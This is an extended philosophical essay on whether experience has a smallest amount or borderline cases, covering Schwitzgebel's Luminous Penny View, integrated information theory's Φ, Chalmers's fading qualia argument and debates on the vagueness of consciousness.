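The number of animals that have ever lived is finite. If some of them had experience, and if we could rank all their amounts on one scale, at least one animal had the smallest amount that has actually occurred, even though a smaller amount was possible. If experience varies along several dimensions, there may be no single smallest amount. One animal might feel only a weak touch and another only a weak taste, with neither having more experience than the other. Each would have a minimal experience, in that any animal with less had none, but neither would have the smallest.

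The lack of a smallest amount matters most when someone tries to measure absence. If an instrument measures experience with an error of at most *e*, a reading of *r* means that the true amount lies between *r* − *e* and *r* + *e*. When *e* is 5 units, for example, a creature with 3 units and a creature with none could both give a reading of 1. A reading above 5 would show that a creature had experience, but no reading of zero or more could show that it had none, because even a reading of zero would be compatible with any amount up to 5 units.

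Better measurement helps only up to a point. If the errors are random and independent, averaging a hundred readings cuts the typical error to a tenth, but no number of readings cuts it to zero, and averaging does nothing about an error that always goes in the same direction. But if experience had a smallest positive amount *m*, and the instrument's error never exceeded some *e* less than half of *m*, one reading would be enough. The reading for a creature with no experience would never exceed *e*, and the reading for a creature with any experience always would. Whether measurement alone could ever establish that a creature feels nothing therefore depends on whether experience has a smallest amount.

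### The Luminous Penny View

Extending his comparison with money, Schwitzgebel uses "Luminous Penny View" for the idea that experience begins with a minimal speck and has no borderline cases. The view is attractive because it explains why we see no dramatic change in behaviour or brain activity where experience begins. If the first step is tiny, we shouldn't expect to notice it.

Schwitzgebel's example of a visual field that shrinks to a grey dot makes this easy to picture, but it is less helpful than it looks. A person with that visual field would still have bodily feelings and thoughts, which we would also need to remove. It is also unclear that the dot is the least possible visual experience, since we can always suppose a smaller or dimmer one. Even if the dot could shrink forever, though, having a dot would still differ sharply from having none. A defender of the view could therefore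 give up the claim that there is a smallest amount of consciousness and still hold that there is a sharp line between some and none.

It is harder to find a creature that has only a speck of experience. Schwitzgebel first considers lizards, which have complex vision. If they have any visual experience, he thinks, it is probably more detailed than a grey dot. It would be odd for a lizard to be conscious without visual experience, and to have only a bare striving or a thought like "here, now". Ants and snails have simpler senses than lizards, but he considers these still much too complex for a single speck of experience.

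If we keep moving to simpler systems, we pass every animal and arrive at something like a thermostat, which distinguishes little more than "too cold" from "okay". The simplest possible experience would belong to the simplest possible sensory system. According to Schwitzgebel, reasoning of this kind led David Chalmers to a panpsychist conclusion in 1996. A defender of the Luminous Penny View must therefore either accept something close to panpsychism or claim that some moderately complex animal has many sensory abilities but only one dot of experience.

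We can picture the dilemma as a graph of a creature's amount of experience against the complexity of its senses. If the line starts to rise at the far left, the thermostat has a speck of experience. If it stays at zero until some point among the animals and then rises gradually, an animal just past that point has only a speck despite its elaborate senses. Or the line might jump from zero to a substantial amount. Schwitzgebel also considers small jumps, under the name "Luminous Nickel View". He thinks they inherit, in somewhat milder form, the problems of finding the right creature and explaining why so little else changes at the jump.

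Schwitzgebel assumes that if a creature has sensory experience, its experience roughly matches its sensory abilities. Humans fit this assumption imperfectly. As Godfrey-Smith explains, many recent theorists think that people sense a great deal without experiencing it, including much of the visual processing that guides their movements. On such theories, experience arises only when information takes a special route, such as through a workspace. The animal in the middle of the graph might then have detailed unconscious vision and a very narrow route that carried only hunger. Nobody has evidence of such an animal, but a person who accepts one of these theories can't dismiss the possibility just because the animal has good eyes.

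Higher-order theories also make it hard to identify a creature with only a minimal experience. Schwitzgebel points out that such a creature would need exactly one representation of itself, with the simplest possible content. He suggests "I exist", and asks what kind of animal would have that thought and no other. People falling asleep or waking up are also poor candidates, because their brain states seem too complicated to produce exactly one speck of experience. Some meditators, however, do report awareness with almost no content.

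Godfrey-Smith thinks that a person's experience at any moment is a broad profile shaped by mood, energy level and bodily sensations, and that this breadth may have evolved before focused attention. If so, the simplest experience might be more like a very poor version of feeling tired or well, spread over the whole animal, than like an experience of a single dot. He holds this view provisionally and notes that other researchers think many animals are rather disunified.

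Schwitzgebel also considers giving up the assumption that a complex experience involves "more" consciousness than a simple one. But then experience could not start from a small amount, and the Luminous Penny View would lose its appeal. He advises anyone looking for a minimal amount of consciousness to ask a panpsychist or someone with a similar view, such as an integrated information theorist.

### How integrated information theory defines zero

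Measurement may never establish that experience is absent, so a theory on which some systems score exactly zero would help. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch defend, is such a theory. Its measure of integrated information is called Φ (phi), and "information" here means what we can infer from a system's present state about its own past and future.

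To calculate Φ, we divide the system into two parts, replace all the signals from one part to the other with random noise, and measure how much information is lost. We leave the signals in the opposite direction alone. We repeat this for every possible division and in both directions. Φ is the smallest loss we find, so it is zero if any cut loses no information. The published versions of the theory treat causes and effects separately and use more elaborate measures, but a simplified calculation that looks only at the past is enough to show how it works.

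Suppose two units, A and B, can each be on or off, and at every step each copies the other. If A is now on and B is off, then one step ago A must have been off and B on. This narrows four possible past states down to one, which gives us two bits of information. If we replace the signals from A to B with noise, we can no longer infer A's past state from B's current state, but we can still infer B's past state from A's current state. We therefore lose one of the two bits. Cutting the signals from B to A also loses one bit, so in this simplified version Φ is one bit.

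If each unit copied its own previous state and ignored the other, the present state would still contain two bits of information about the past. But no signals would run between the units, so cutting them apart would lose no information. Φ would be zero, and the pair as a whole would have no experience.

Feed-forward systems, in which signals travel in only one direction, also score zero. Suppose A takes its state from outside and B copies A. Noise on the path from A to B would destroy information, but a cut from B to A destroys none, because there is no path in that direction. The least damaging cut determines Φ, so Φ is zero. The same is true of a feed-forward system with a billion units, because we can always separate an earlier stage from a later one and cut in the direction in which no signals travel.

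Suppose the two units that copy each other sometimes make mistakes. If each copies correctly 60 per cent of the time, the simplified Φ falls to about 0.03 bits. At 51 per cent it is about 0.0003 bits, and at 50 per cent, where the copying is no better than tossing a coin, it is zero. The simplified Φ therefore has a true zero but no smallest positive value. On Koch's reading, the two units would have a tiny amount of experience at 51 per cent and none at 50.

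### The exclusion rule

Overlapping systems can all have a positive Φ. For example, a brain, half of that brain, and the brain together with something connected to it may each have one. Under the theory's exclusion rule, the system with the highest Φ has experience and the others have none. Koch's claim about tiny amounts applies only to systems with a higher Φ than any system they overlap.

Under the rule, a very small difference in Φ can change the number of subjects. Imagine that we slowly connect two brains, each with a Φ of 10. While the Φ of the combined system is 9.99, there are two subjects. One more connection might raise it to 10.01, and a single subject would then replace the original two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that these lines are implausibly sharp, because tiny structural differences can make arbitrarily large differences to the number of subjects. Defenders of the theory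 reply that every experience is definite, with some things in it and others outside, so something must fix its borders. This is a reason to want some rule, but it doesn't make this one more plausible.

The rule also has a strange consequence for simple animals such as *Hydra*, which has four separate nerve nets. If no signals passed between the nets, and if we counted only nerve cells, the four nets together would have a Φ of zero, but each net could still have a positive Φ. The animal would then contain up to four traces of experience, none of which belonged to the whole animal. This is only an illustration, because signals through muscles and other tissue might change the result, but it shows that asking whether a *Hydra* has a trace of experience may be the wrong question on this theory.

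Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for most animals. A system of *n* units has 2ⁿ − 2 of the one-way cuts described above, so two units have two cuts and ten have 1,022. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, which gives around 2 × 10⁹⁰ cuts, even before we compare overlapping systems. Researchers therefore have to approximate Φ, and as with any measurement that has some error, they can't tell a value of zero from one slightly above it. Φ is clearly zero only when a system's structure guarantees it, as in feed-forward systems. Nervous systems usually contain loops, so the theory will seldom let us rule out experience in an animal this way.

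### Objections to the theory

Tononi derives the requirements for experience from axioms that are supposed to be self-evidently true of every experience, including that it is unified. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne* explains that Tim Bayne questions this method because people have different intuitions about whether consciousness is always unified, and introspection may not be able to settle it. He proposes that researchers treat consciousness as a natural kind, starting with properties that tend to occur together and looking for the mechanism that explains why they do. He allows that this mechanism might be integrated information, so his objection is to the claim that the axioms are certain. But a verdict of zero experience needs that certainty, because if the axioms describe only human experience, a system could fail them and still have some other kind.

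The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that very simple devices could have a higher Φ than a human brain. His examples included a large grid of identical logic gates that does nothing we would call intelligent. Tononi accepted the result and said that such a grid would be conscious. He thought Aaronson was wrongly relying on intuitions about intelligence. Tononi's reply is consistent, but it fits poorly with the ordinary expectation that the simplest things would have the least experience, because his theory allows a simple thing to have an enormous amount.

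Another objection, made by Adrien Doerig and colleagues in 2019, is that experiments can't test the theory. For any network with loops, engineers could in principle build a feed-forward network that produced the same outputs from the same inputs over a limited period. The looped network could have a high Φ and the feed-forward one would have none, yet both would give the same reports and pass the same tests. Defenders reply that experience depends on what a system is, not on what it does, and that scientists can test the theory on human brains and then extend it. But the human evidence comes from people who report their experiences, so it can't show directly that a system with identical reports and a Φ of zero feels nothing.

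The dispute sharpened in 2025. A large group of researchers published a commentary in *Nature Neuroscience* calling integrated information theory unscientific, arguing that its core claims are untestable. Tononi and other supporters defended it in the same journal. The Cogitate Consortium reported in *Nature* an experiment that tested rival predictions agreed on beforehand by supporters of integrated information theory and of global workspace theory. The researchers recorded brain activity while people looked at faces, objects and letters. Some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image remained, as the integrated information theorists had predicted. But the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony within the back of the brain that those theorists had also predicted. Other results counted against global workspace theory.

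The experiment didn't measure Φ, and all its participants were plainly conscious, so it bears only indirectly on whether a value just above zero brings a trace of experience. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) opens by claiming that experts don't know whether advanced AI systems will be conscious, and that society won't know either. Someone equally doubtful about simple animals can accept every step in the calculation of Φ and still not know whether a score of zero means nothing is felt.

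## Is there a sharp line between none and some?

Integrated information theory implies a sharp line, because a system's Φ is either zero or greater than zero. Most other theories explain experience in terms of quantities with no obvious cut-off. Information may reach two or three processes in one brain and hundreds in another, and it is hard to believe that experience begins at exactly seventeen processes. Schwitzgebel's main argument for borderline cases starts from this difficulty.

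### The four options

Schwitzgebel gives four possible answers to the question of what has experience. Eliminativists say that nothing does, and panpsychists say that everything does. If both are wrong, some things have experience and others don't, and the division between them is either sharp or has borderline cases. These answers cover every possibility, so anyone who rejects three must accept the remaining one.

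A sharp line could fall almost anywhere. One species of toad might have just enough of whatever matters for a trace of experience, while a nearly identical species had none. Or humans might be the only animals with experience, and the line would lie among their ancestors, perhaps between *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*. In a blog post, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel listed human exceptionalism as a separate option, but his later paper treats it as one possible place for a sharp line. If there is instead a band of borderline cases, it could be narrow or wide. Among living animals, it might contain only cnidarians, such as anemones, or everything from jellyfish to lizards.

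Schwitzgebel finds eliminativism and panpsychism highly counterintuitive, but he also thinks that something contrary to common sense must be true about consciousness, so he gives this little weight. He argues that neither view avoids the choice between a sharp line and borderline cases. A panpsychist who says that an electron has experience must also say whether a pair of electrons has an experience of its own, and whether any scattered collection of particles does. If every collection does, each particle in a person's body belongs to an absurd number of conscious systems, a number with about 10⁷⁹ digits. A few panpsychists may accept this. The rest have to separate the collections that are conscious systems from those that aren't, and that division is either sharp or has borderline cases. An anemone's electrons could therefore have experience even if the anemone had none.

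Eliminativists reject philosophers' concept of experience, perhaps because they think it carries false assumptions about immaterial or infallibly known states. They still need a word for the psychological property that is present when a person feels a pinch and absent when a fingernail grows. Schwitzgebel suggests "quasi-consciousness", and we can still ask where quasi-consciousness begins.

### Graded bases

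Schwitzgebel argues that on most naturalistic theories, experience is more like baldness than like a property with a sharp boundary. Baldness depends on how many hairs a person has, and perhaps on how long and thick they are. These vary by small steps, and nobody thinks that losing one particular hair makes a man bald. Other properties do have sharp boundaries. The number 3.999 is approximately four but definitely not exactly four, and an electron in an atom is either in its lowest orbital or not, if we ignore quantum superposition.

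| Theory | What varies by small steps | What would need an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast theories, such as Daniel Dennett's "fame in the brain" | How widely a state affects memory, speech and planning | How many processes must it reach, and for how long? |
| Global workspace theory | How much information different processes share | How centralized must the sharing be? |
| Learning-based theories | How flexibly an animal learns associations | How flexible is flexible enough? |
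| Theories based on trace conditioning, in which an animal links two events separated by a gap | How long a gap the animal's memory can bridge | How long must the memory last, and in which senses? |
| Theories based on a central model for action | How stable the model of body and surroundings is | How well must it match needs with opportunities? |
| Higher-order theories | How sophisticated an animal's representation of its own states is | What is the least that counts as representing a state as one's own? |
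| Theories based on recurrent feedback | How much signals travel back and forth between brain areas | How much feedback is enough? |

Even if experience depends on a quantity that comes in degrees, it doesn't strictly follow that experience has borderline cases. Length varies smoothly, but nothing is a borderline case of having length. The argument also needs the premise that experience requires *enough* of the quantity. If any amount were sufficient, there would be a sharp line. A workspace theorist could say that the slightest sharing of information brings a trace of experience. But jellyfish, snails and very simple machines all share some information internally, so this theorist would end up close to panpsychism. Sharing would probably still have borderline cases, such as a signal that only occasionally reaches a second process and has almost no effect there.

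The argument is therefore good against theories that explain experience by ordinary cognitive capacities. It is much weaker against integrated information theory, which defines integrated information exactly and, leaving aside the exclusion rule, holds that any positive amount is enough for experience.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The best-known series of small steps comes from David Chalmers's fading qualia argument of 1996 ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Chalmers wanted to show that experience depends only on how a system's parts affect one another, not on their material. He wasn't trying to find where experience begins. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) reconstructs the argument and uses borderline cases to answer it.

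Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Robot has silicon chips in place of neurons, and its parts affect one another exactly as Dave's do. Suppose Robot still has no experience, because silicon is the wrong material. Now we replace one of Dave's neurons with a chip that does the same job, then another, until no biological material remains. Every system in the series behaves exactly as Dave does, including in what it says. Since Dave has experience and Robot has none, experience must be lost along the way.

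Chalmers considers two ways this could happen. Vivid experience might vanish completely when we replace one particular neuron. He thinks this would be arbitrary and would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any we find elsewhere. Or experience might fade. Halfway along the series, Joe would see tepid pink where Dave sees bright red and hear a distant rumble where Dave hears a roaring crowd. But Joe would still report a vivid experience and couldn't notice his mistake, because his chips and neurons do exactly what Dave's neurons do. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational person with nothing wrong with him could be so badly mistaken about his own experience. He concludes that Robot must have experience too, and argues separately that it would be the same as Dave's.

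The four options imply different things about Joe. If nothing has experience, Dave had none to lose. If every collection of particles has experience, so do Joe and Robot, though theirs may be nothing like Dave's. If there is a sharp line, one particular neuron makes the difference, and experience either stays vivid right up to that neuron or has already faded to a trace by then. If there are borderline cases, Joe may be one of them.

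Mogensen develops the last of these. Suppose experience is a particular pattern of brain activity spread over many groups of neurons. As chips replace the neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether it is still *brain* activity. He compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace its metal with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze on the pedestal, but there is definitely no bronze of anyone else. Likewise, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience. Joe therefore doesn't see pale colours and mistake them for bright ones. He may wrongly believe that he is definitely conscious, but so may Robot, and Chalmers claimed accurate self-knowledge only for conscious beings.

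A toy example shows how this avoids a sudden loss. Suppose a brain has 100 neurons, and the phrase "brain activity" clearly applies with up to 40 chips and clearly doesn't with 60 or more. There are then twenty acceptable ways to make the phrase exact, by setting the maximum number of chips anywhere from 40 to 59. A system with 45 chips has brain activity on fifteen of them, and a system with 55 chips on five. According to supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, a sentence is true only if it is true on all twenty. "Experience is present with 49 chips and absent with 50" is true on only one, so it isn't true, and neither is the equivalent sentence for any other pair of neighbouring numbers. However, "experience stops at some number of chips" is true on all twenty. Supervaluationists therefore have to accept that experience stops at some number of chips, although there is no particular number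 at which it stops, and many people find this odd.

Epistemicists about vagueness think every vague word has an exact cut-off that we can't discover, so they must accept that vivid experience ends abruptly at one particular neuron. Mogensen argues that even this is less absurd than Chalmers supposed. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter until no sentence is left, but every legible copy describes the socks as equally bright. The physical basis of an experience might decay in the same way while the experience still represented a bright, loud game.

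On either account, nothing in the series definitely has only a trace of experience. Joe has all of Dave's experience, or it is indeterminate whether he has it, or he has none. So we can't assume that experience always becomes minimal before it disappears.

Mogensen's answer depends on a controversial assumption. If we replaced only the neurons that encode visual information, we might expect Joe to lose his visual experience and keep the rest. He would then be blind without noticing. To avoid this result, Mogensen assumes that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole, so Joe can't lose them one at a time. Chalmers accepts a view of this kind. People who reject it often do so because they think activity in a small region at the back of the brain can produce visual experience on its own. But such activity might be unavailable for report, in which case people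 could be wrong about their experience, and Chalmers's objection to fading would be weaker. Patients with Anton syndrome are in fact blind without noticing it.

The series also has limited bearing on simple animals, because it changes a brain's material but not its organization, and an anemone differs from a person mainly in organization. If Chalmers is right, experience never comes close to disappearing at any point in the series. A series that removed neurons instead of replacing them would be a better model of minimal experience. Behaviour would change along with the brain, so Chalmers's point about Joe's mistaken reports would no longer apply.

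### Freezing water and snapping beams

Gradual changes can have sudden effects. Water cools gradually and then freezes, and a beam bends a little more with each added kilogram until it snaps. Perhaps experience likewise appears all at once when a workspace reaches a certain size, even though workspaces grow gradually. Schwitzgebel calls this the Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View.

These examples don't have a perfectly sharp line, since water takes time to freeze and a beam takes time to break. If experience could never be borderline, even for a millisecond, it would have to begin more abruptly than the brain changes that produce it, unless those changes involved jumps at the quantum level.

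When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that we can cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. Schwitzgebel argues that if experience began in the same way, we should see many other changes at the same moment. Waking up does bring many changes at once, including in the brain's electrical activity and in memory, but experience doesn't begin there, because people dream. It doesn't begin with the sleep stage known for long, story-like dreams either, since people also report dreams from other stages. Schwitzgebel also finds no moment in human development, and no point among the animals, at which a wide range of capacities appears together.

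Alternatively, the line could be sharp because experience starts suddenly while almost nothing else changes. Experience would then change enormously while its supposed basis, such as the sharing of information, hardly changed. Scientists' tests would miss the change. Experience would also have almost no effect on what people do, which few of us believe.

A defender of the sharp line might define "consciousness₁" as beginning at one size of workspace, "consciousness₂" at the next size up, and so on, and then claim that exactly one of these properties is real consciousness. Schwitzgebel replies that either something important changes at the size where that property begins, which we still lack evidence for, or we have no reason to care about that property more than its neighbours.

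The dilemma assumes that the first step into experience is large. The Luminous Penny View avoids it by making the step tiny, though its defenders then have trouble identifying a creature with so little experience. The dilemma also allows that experience may begin suddenly in most cases. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist, holds that sudden transitions are typical in the human brain. Schwitzgebel does not dispute this, but he rejects the much stronger claim that borderline cases never occur.

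In 2024, Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez proposed a mathematical model of how experience could end suddenly, which Mogensen discusses. Let *H* be how vivid a person's experience is, and let *L* rise and fall with the number of active neurons. Vividness changes over time at the rate *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵. When *L* is zero, a vividness of 1 is stable. As fewer neurons remain active and *L* falls to −0.25, the stable vividness falls only to about 0.71. But if *L* falls any further, the rate is negative for every positive *H*, and vividness declines towards zero.

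A very small loss of neurons can therefore have a large effect, without any break in the laws of nature. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that *H* still passes through every intermediate value as it falls, and that the equation alone doesn't determine whether the fall is fast. The equation also can't represent the absence of experience, because *H* approaches zero but never reaches it. A person's experience would keep getting fainter without ever stopping.

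### Antony on competence

Michael Antony argues that our concept of consciousness isn't vague. In Schwitzgebel's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To be competent with a vague concept, we must be able to conceive of clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases.
2. To conceive of borderline cases, we must be able to represent a series in which a thing's parts or properties change gradually, from a clear non-case to a clear case.
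3. We can't represent such a series for "conscious state".
4. So, if we are competent with the concept, it isn't vague.

For "bald", the series is a row of men with less and less hair. Antony thinks "conscious state" has no counterpart to hair. Having a point of view can't be the counterpart, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Having a certain number of connected neurons can't be either, because the concept of a conscious state is neutral between theories. Dualists and materialists can both use it, and dualists don't think being conscious consists in having enough neurons.

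In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon agrees with Antony's conclusion but thinks the argument fails. Read literally, Antony's condition on vague concepts is so weak that merely requiring a thing to exist would satisfy it. Antony seems to mean something stronger, that a vague concept must come with a dimension of variation that explains why a thing is a case, a non-case or a borderline case. Berit Brogaard has objected that "bald" would then not be vague, presumably because hair varies in number, length and arrangement all at once. Simon also doubts the third premise, because someone might think the concept of consciousness requires functional complexity, even if complexity isn't enough for consciousness. A series of increasingly complex systems would then meet Antony's condition.

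Schwitzgebel questions whether we are fully competent with the concept of consciousness. In 1500, people had a poor understanding of gold, planets and living things, but their words still referred to them. They may have thought that there was a smooth range of cases between lead and gold, and a sharp line between living and lifeless things. The truth turned out to be closer to the reverse in both cases. Our concept of consciousness might be similarly incomplete, so that we recognize clear cases but can't conceive of borderline ones. Antony suggests that we may develop a graded concept of consciousness as we learn more, so he and Schwitzgebel may not disagree much.

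One remaining worry is that conscious states all seem fully conscious, with none closer to the borderline than others. Baldness is different, because of two men who are definitely bald, one may have slightly more hair and so be closer to the borderline. Schwitzgebel offers two replies. The first is that consciousness may be like the category of vehicles. A car and a bicycle are both plainly vehicles, and neither is closer to the borderline, yet a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline case. The second is that conscious states may differ after all in how vivid they are or how widely the brain broadcasts them, and the less vivid or less widely broadcast ones may be closer to the borderline. He prefers not to depend on the second reply, which is probably wise, since a faint experience is still definitely an experience.

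### Simon on showing a borderline case

Simon also wants to rule out borderline cases, but he starts from what makes something a borderline case. A man who is 5 feet 10 inches tall, in a room of average European men, is a borderline case of "tall". A competent speaker who is told his height and who else is in the room can see why. Simon calls such a description a positive characterization. It has to let the speaker see that the case is borderline, so merely calling the man "a borderline case of a tall man" doesn't qualify.

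His argument has four main steps.

1. Every borderline case of every predicate has a positive characterization.
2. Zombies, which are physical duplicates of conscious people with no experience, are conceivable. So we can't deduce from physical facts alone, even with a perfect command of the language, that anything has experience or is even a borderline case of it.
3. It follows that no purely physical or functional description is a positive characterization of borderline consciousness.
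4. No other description is one either, so consciousness has no borderline cases.

Even if we described every cell in the anemone's nerve nets and every signal between them, we could still conceive of an anemone that fitted the description and definitely had no experience. The description therefore couldn't show that the anemone was a borderline case.

For the fourth step, Simon goes through the remaining candidate descriptions. Some only say that a case is borderline. Others rely on a further borderline case, such as a creature that definitely feels either pain or nothing, but it is vague which. We would then need a positive characterization of borderline pain, which is just as hard to find. Descriptions of falling asleep, or of listening to quieter and quieter sounds, are equally compatible with a sharp cut-off that we don't know about, though they tempt us to think that consciousness is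 vague. Simon admits that he has no general proof that every description fails.

The argument assumes less than the familiar zombie argument against materialism. It requires only that zombies be conceivable, so it doesn't depend on the disputed step from what we can conceive to what could exist. Simon allows one exception to his conclusion. Russellian monists think that physics describes how matter behaves but leaves out what it is in itself, and that this inner nature explains experience. If they are right, we might one day have concepts that let us characterize borderline cases, and "conscious" would turn out to have been vague all along.

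Schwitzgebel replies to Simon, as he does to Antony, that our failure to characterize borderline cases may show only the limits of our concepts. This challenges the first premise, which is easy to accept for "tall" and "orange", since people use these words for features they can see, but harder to accept for a word whose meaning we fix by pointing to examples without knowing what underlying feature they share.

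Simon supposes that consciousness is an oscillation in the brain at roughly 40 hertz. An oscillation slightly too fast to be clearly "roughly 40 hertz" would then seem to be a borderline case of consciousness. Simon answers that the identity between the two properties would explain this, not anything a competent speaker knows about the word "conscious", so the case doesn't show that the word is vague. He may be right, given how he uses "vague". But he also separates vagueness from other kinds of indeterminacy and says his argument doesn't rule out some of these. Someone who wants to know whether there is a fact about the anemone will care about indeterminacy of any kind.

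### Hall and vague knowledge

Geoffrey Hall criticizes both arguments in another way in *Is Consciousness Vague?* According to Schwitzgebel, Hall relies mainly on the logic of vagueness and on how vagueness relates to knowledge. If it is vague whether a state is conscious, it may also be vague whether anyone knows certain things about that state. Then we should not expect to find borderline cases that everyone can clearly recognize.

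The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* contains a simple version of this idea and refers readers to Hall for the details. In sympathetic imagination, we put ourselves in a state that resembles the one we are imagining, and a state that resembled a borderline conscious one would presumably be borderline conscious too. Our attempt to imagine a borderline case would then be a borderline success at best.

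This differs slightly from Schwitzgebel's explanation, in which we either imagine a definite experience or feel that we have failed. Either explanation would account for the lack of clear examples, so that lack alone doesn't establish Antony and Simon's view.

The reviewer also sees no obstacle to conceiving of borderline cases from the outside. On one theory, consciousness consists of having representations that are ready to guide action. We can conceive of a representation that is only partly ready, and if the theory is true, we have then conceived of a borderline case of consciousness, whether or not we realize it.

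### Which property does "conscious" pick out?

David Papineau agrees that "conscious" has indeterminate cases, but he doesn't think this is because experience lies along a continuum. He compares the word to a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked like whale oil. If the Inuit word referred to a substance with a certain chemical make-up, it didn't apply to the new product, but if it referred to anything that looked and worked like whale oil, it did. Nobody had ever needed to decide which it meant, so there was probably no correct answer.

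Papineau thinks "conscious" is similar. In ordinary people, a certain kind of brain state always occurs together with a certain functional state, and he thinks nothing determines which of the two the word refers to. Robot has the functional state but not the brain state, so it would be indeterminate whether Robot is conscious. This would be so even if every relevant quantity were at its maximum or at zero, so the indeterminacy wouldn't come from Robot having an intermediate amount of anything.

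Schwitzgebel calls this "kind indeterminacy" and distinguishes it from the "in-betweenness indeterminacy" he defends. He is less sure that kind indeterminacy exists, because he thinks the clear examples of experience share one obvious property and that "conscious" refers to it. But his argument would still hold if Papineau were right, because if "conscious" could refer to either of two properties and each has a graded basis, there will be borderline cases whichever one we choose.

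Schwitzgebel lists Carruthers among the philosophers who reject borderline consciousness, while Mogensen cites the same book, *Human and Animal Minds*, for an argument that indeterminate cases are possible. Both descriptions seem fair. Carruthers denies that experience could be partly present in a person, but he identifies experience with global broadcasting of the human kind, and thinks it may be indeterminate whether an animal's brain has the same architecture. His claim that there is no fact of the matter about whether many animals are conscious is closer to Papineau's view than to Schwitzgebel's, because it concerns how far our concept extends rather than an intermediate amount of experience.

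If Schwitzgebel is right, an indeterminate animal lies near a boundary in nature, and we could use a good theory to locate that boundary roughly. But we might have a complete theory of the brain and still find several boundaries, with no reason to prefer one, if Papineau is right.

### Tye and Goff

Tye used to think consciousness is vague. His example was a person listening through headphones to a tone that gets quieter until the person can't tell whether it is still playing. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he gives up this example because people can hear silence, so the listener is definitely having an experience throughout, though its content may be unclear.

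In *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), a blog post about the book, Schwitzgebel explains the resulting paradox. Consciousness seems to depend on physical properties, and nearly all of these have fuzzy boundaries, so consciousness must have them too. But we can't conceive of a borderline case, so it seems consciousness can't have fuzzy boundaries.

Tye's solution is to split consciousness into two elements: representation, which is vague, and what he calls consciousness*, which is always either present or absent. Consciousness* has no content of its own and belongs to the most basic particles. Quarks are conscious* but not conscious, because they represent nothing. An animal is conscious when consciousness* transfers from its particles to representations that are ready to guide action and thought. Rocks have no such representations, so nothing transfers in them. Tye compares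 this with a play whose acts are all elegant, where the elegance of the whole depends on how the acts fit together.

This does not seem to help. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the sharp line now falls where consciousness* transfers, and Tye admits that it can be vague whether an animal's representations are ready in the right way. If he thinks it arbitrary for a materialist to draw a line among nearly identical brains, it should be just as arbitrary to say which of them receive consciousness*. The philosopher P. D. Magnus raised a related problem in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post. Suppose some particles lack consciousness*, and we swap them one by one for the electrons in a person's body. One or two would surely make no difference, but a hundred might, or a thousand, or 10²³. Schwitzgebel could think of replies for Tye, such as that a single conscious* particle is enough,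 but he found them inelegant.

Tye replied in the same comments that the borderline cases he accepts concern *what* someone experiences, and that there is always something on-or-off about consciousness itself. This fits a listener who may or may not be hearing a faint tone, but it doesn't help much with simple animals. Tye argues in the book that honeybees are conscious and box jellyfish are not. Schwitzgebel says in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* that we could place the borderline animals between the two without mentioning consciousness* at all.

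Philip Goff uses the paradox to argue for a more familiar panpsychism. On one common theory, a word is vague because speakers haven't decided which of several exact properties it refers to. We could make "bald" exact by choosing a number of hairs, as anyone who understands the word can see. Goff argues that if reflection on our own experience reveals what consciousness is, as many dualists believe, we should also be able to work out all the ways of making "conscious" exact. Since he finds borderline consciousness unacceptable, he concludes that everything is conscious.

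Schwitzgebel argues that ordinary materialists who think some things lack experience should believe in borderline cases, but he accepts that someone certain such cases are impossible can give up ordinary materialism instead. The choice depends on whether we are more confident in ordinary materialism or in the impossibility of borderline cases. The second seems weaker, because we would probably be convinced of it even if borderline cases existed. Panpsychism also helps less than it appears to, since most panpsychists still have to say which collections of particles have an experience of their own.

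### The comparison with life

Defenders of borderline consciousness often compare it with life. In the nineteenth century, many people would have said that nothing could be a borderline case of life, because only living things had a vital force. Biologists stopped believing in a vital force, and many people now accept viruses as borderline cases. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that the belief in a sharp line for consciousness may similarly come from a dualism that few materialists would defend openly.

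Tye rejects the comparison between consciousness and life. He says that if our concept of consciousness changed as the concept of life did, we would have to conclude that experience never existed, which is absurd in a way that giving up the vital force is not. The reviewer replies that nobody is suggesting this. People stopped believing in the vital force without concluding that nothing is alive, and we could likewise discover that experience isn't something extra and non-physical without concluding that it doesn't exist.

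The reviewer seems to be right about this, but it isn't clear what the history of the word "life" shows. Antony thinks that people in 1750 wouldn't have recognized viruses as borderline cases, and that we do now because we have changed the concept. Simon objects that they might have had the same concept as we do and not noticed that it was vague. If Antony is right, people could come to use "conscious" for something vague without showing that what we mean by it now is vague. But if people in 1750 did have our concept of life, then consciousness as we already understand it could also have borderline cases we haven't noticed.

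A virus has genes and evolves, but it has no metabolism of its own and needs a host cell to reproduce. Once we know which features of life it has and which it lacks, there is nothing left to find out about whether it is *really* alive. With an anemone, by contrast, most people think they could know everything about its nerve nets and still wonder whether it feels anything. Carruthers would say that this further question is an illusion. Schwitzgebel would say that we don't yet know which features matter, so we can't tell how many of them the anemone has. The example of life shows that people can be confident of a sharp line where there is none, but it doesn't show whether they are making the same mistake about experience.

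## Can people tell a faint experience from none in themselves?

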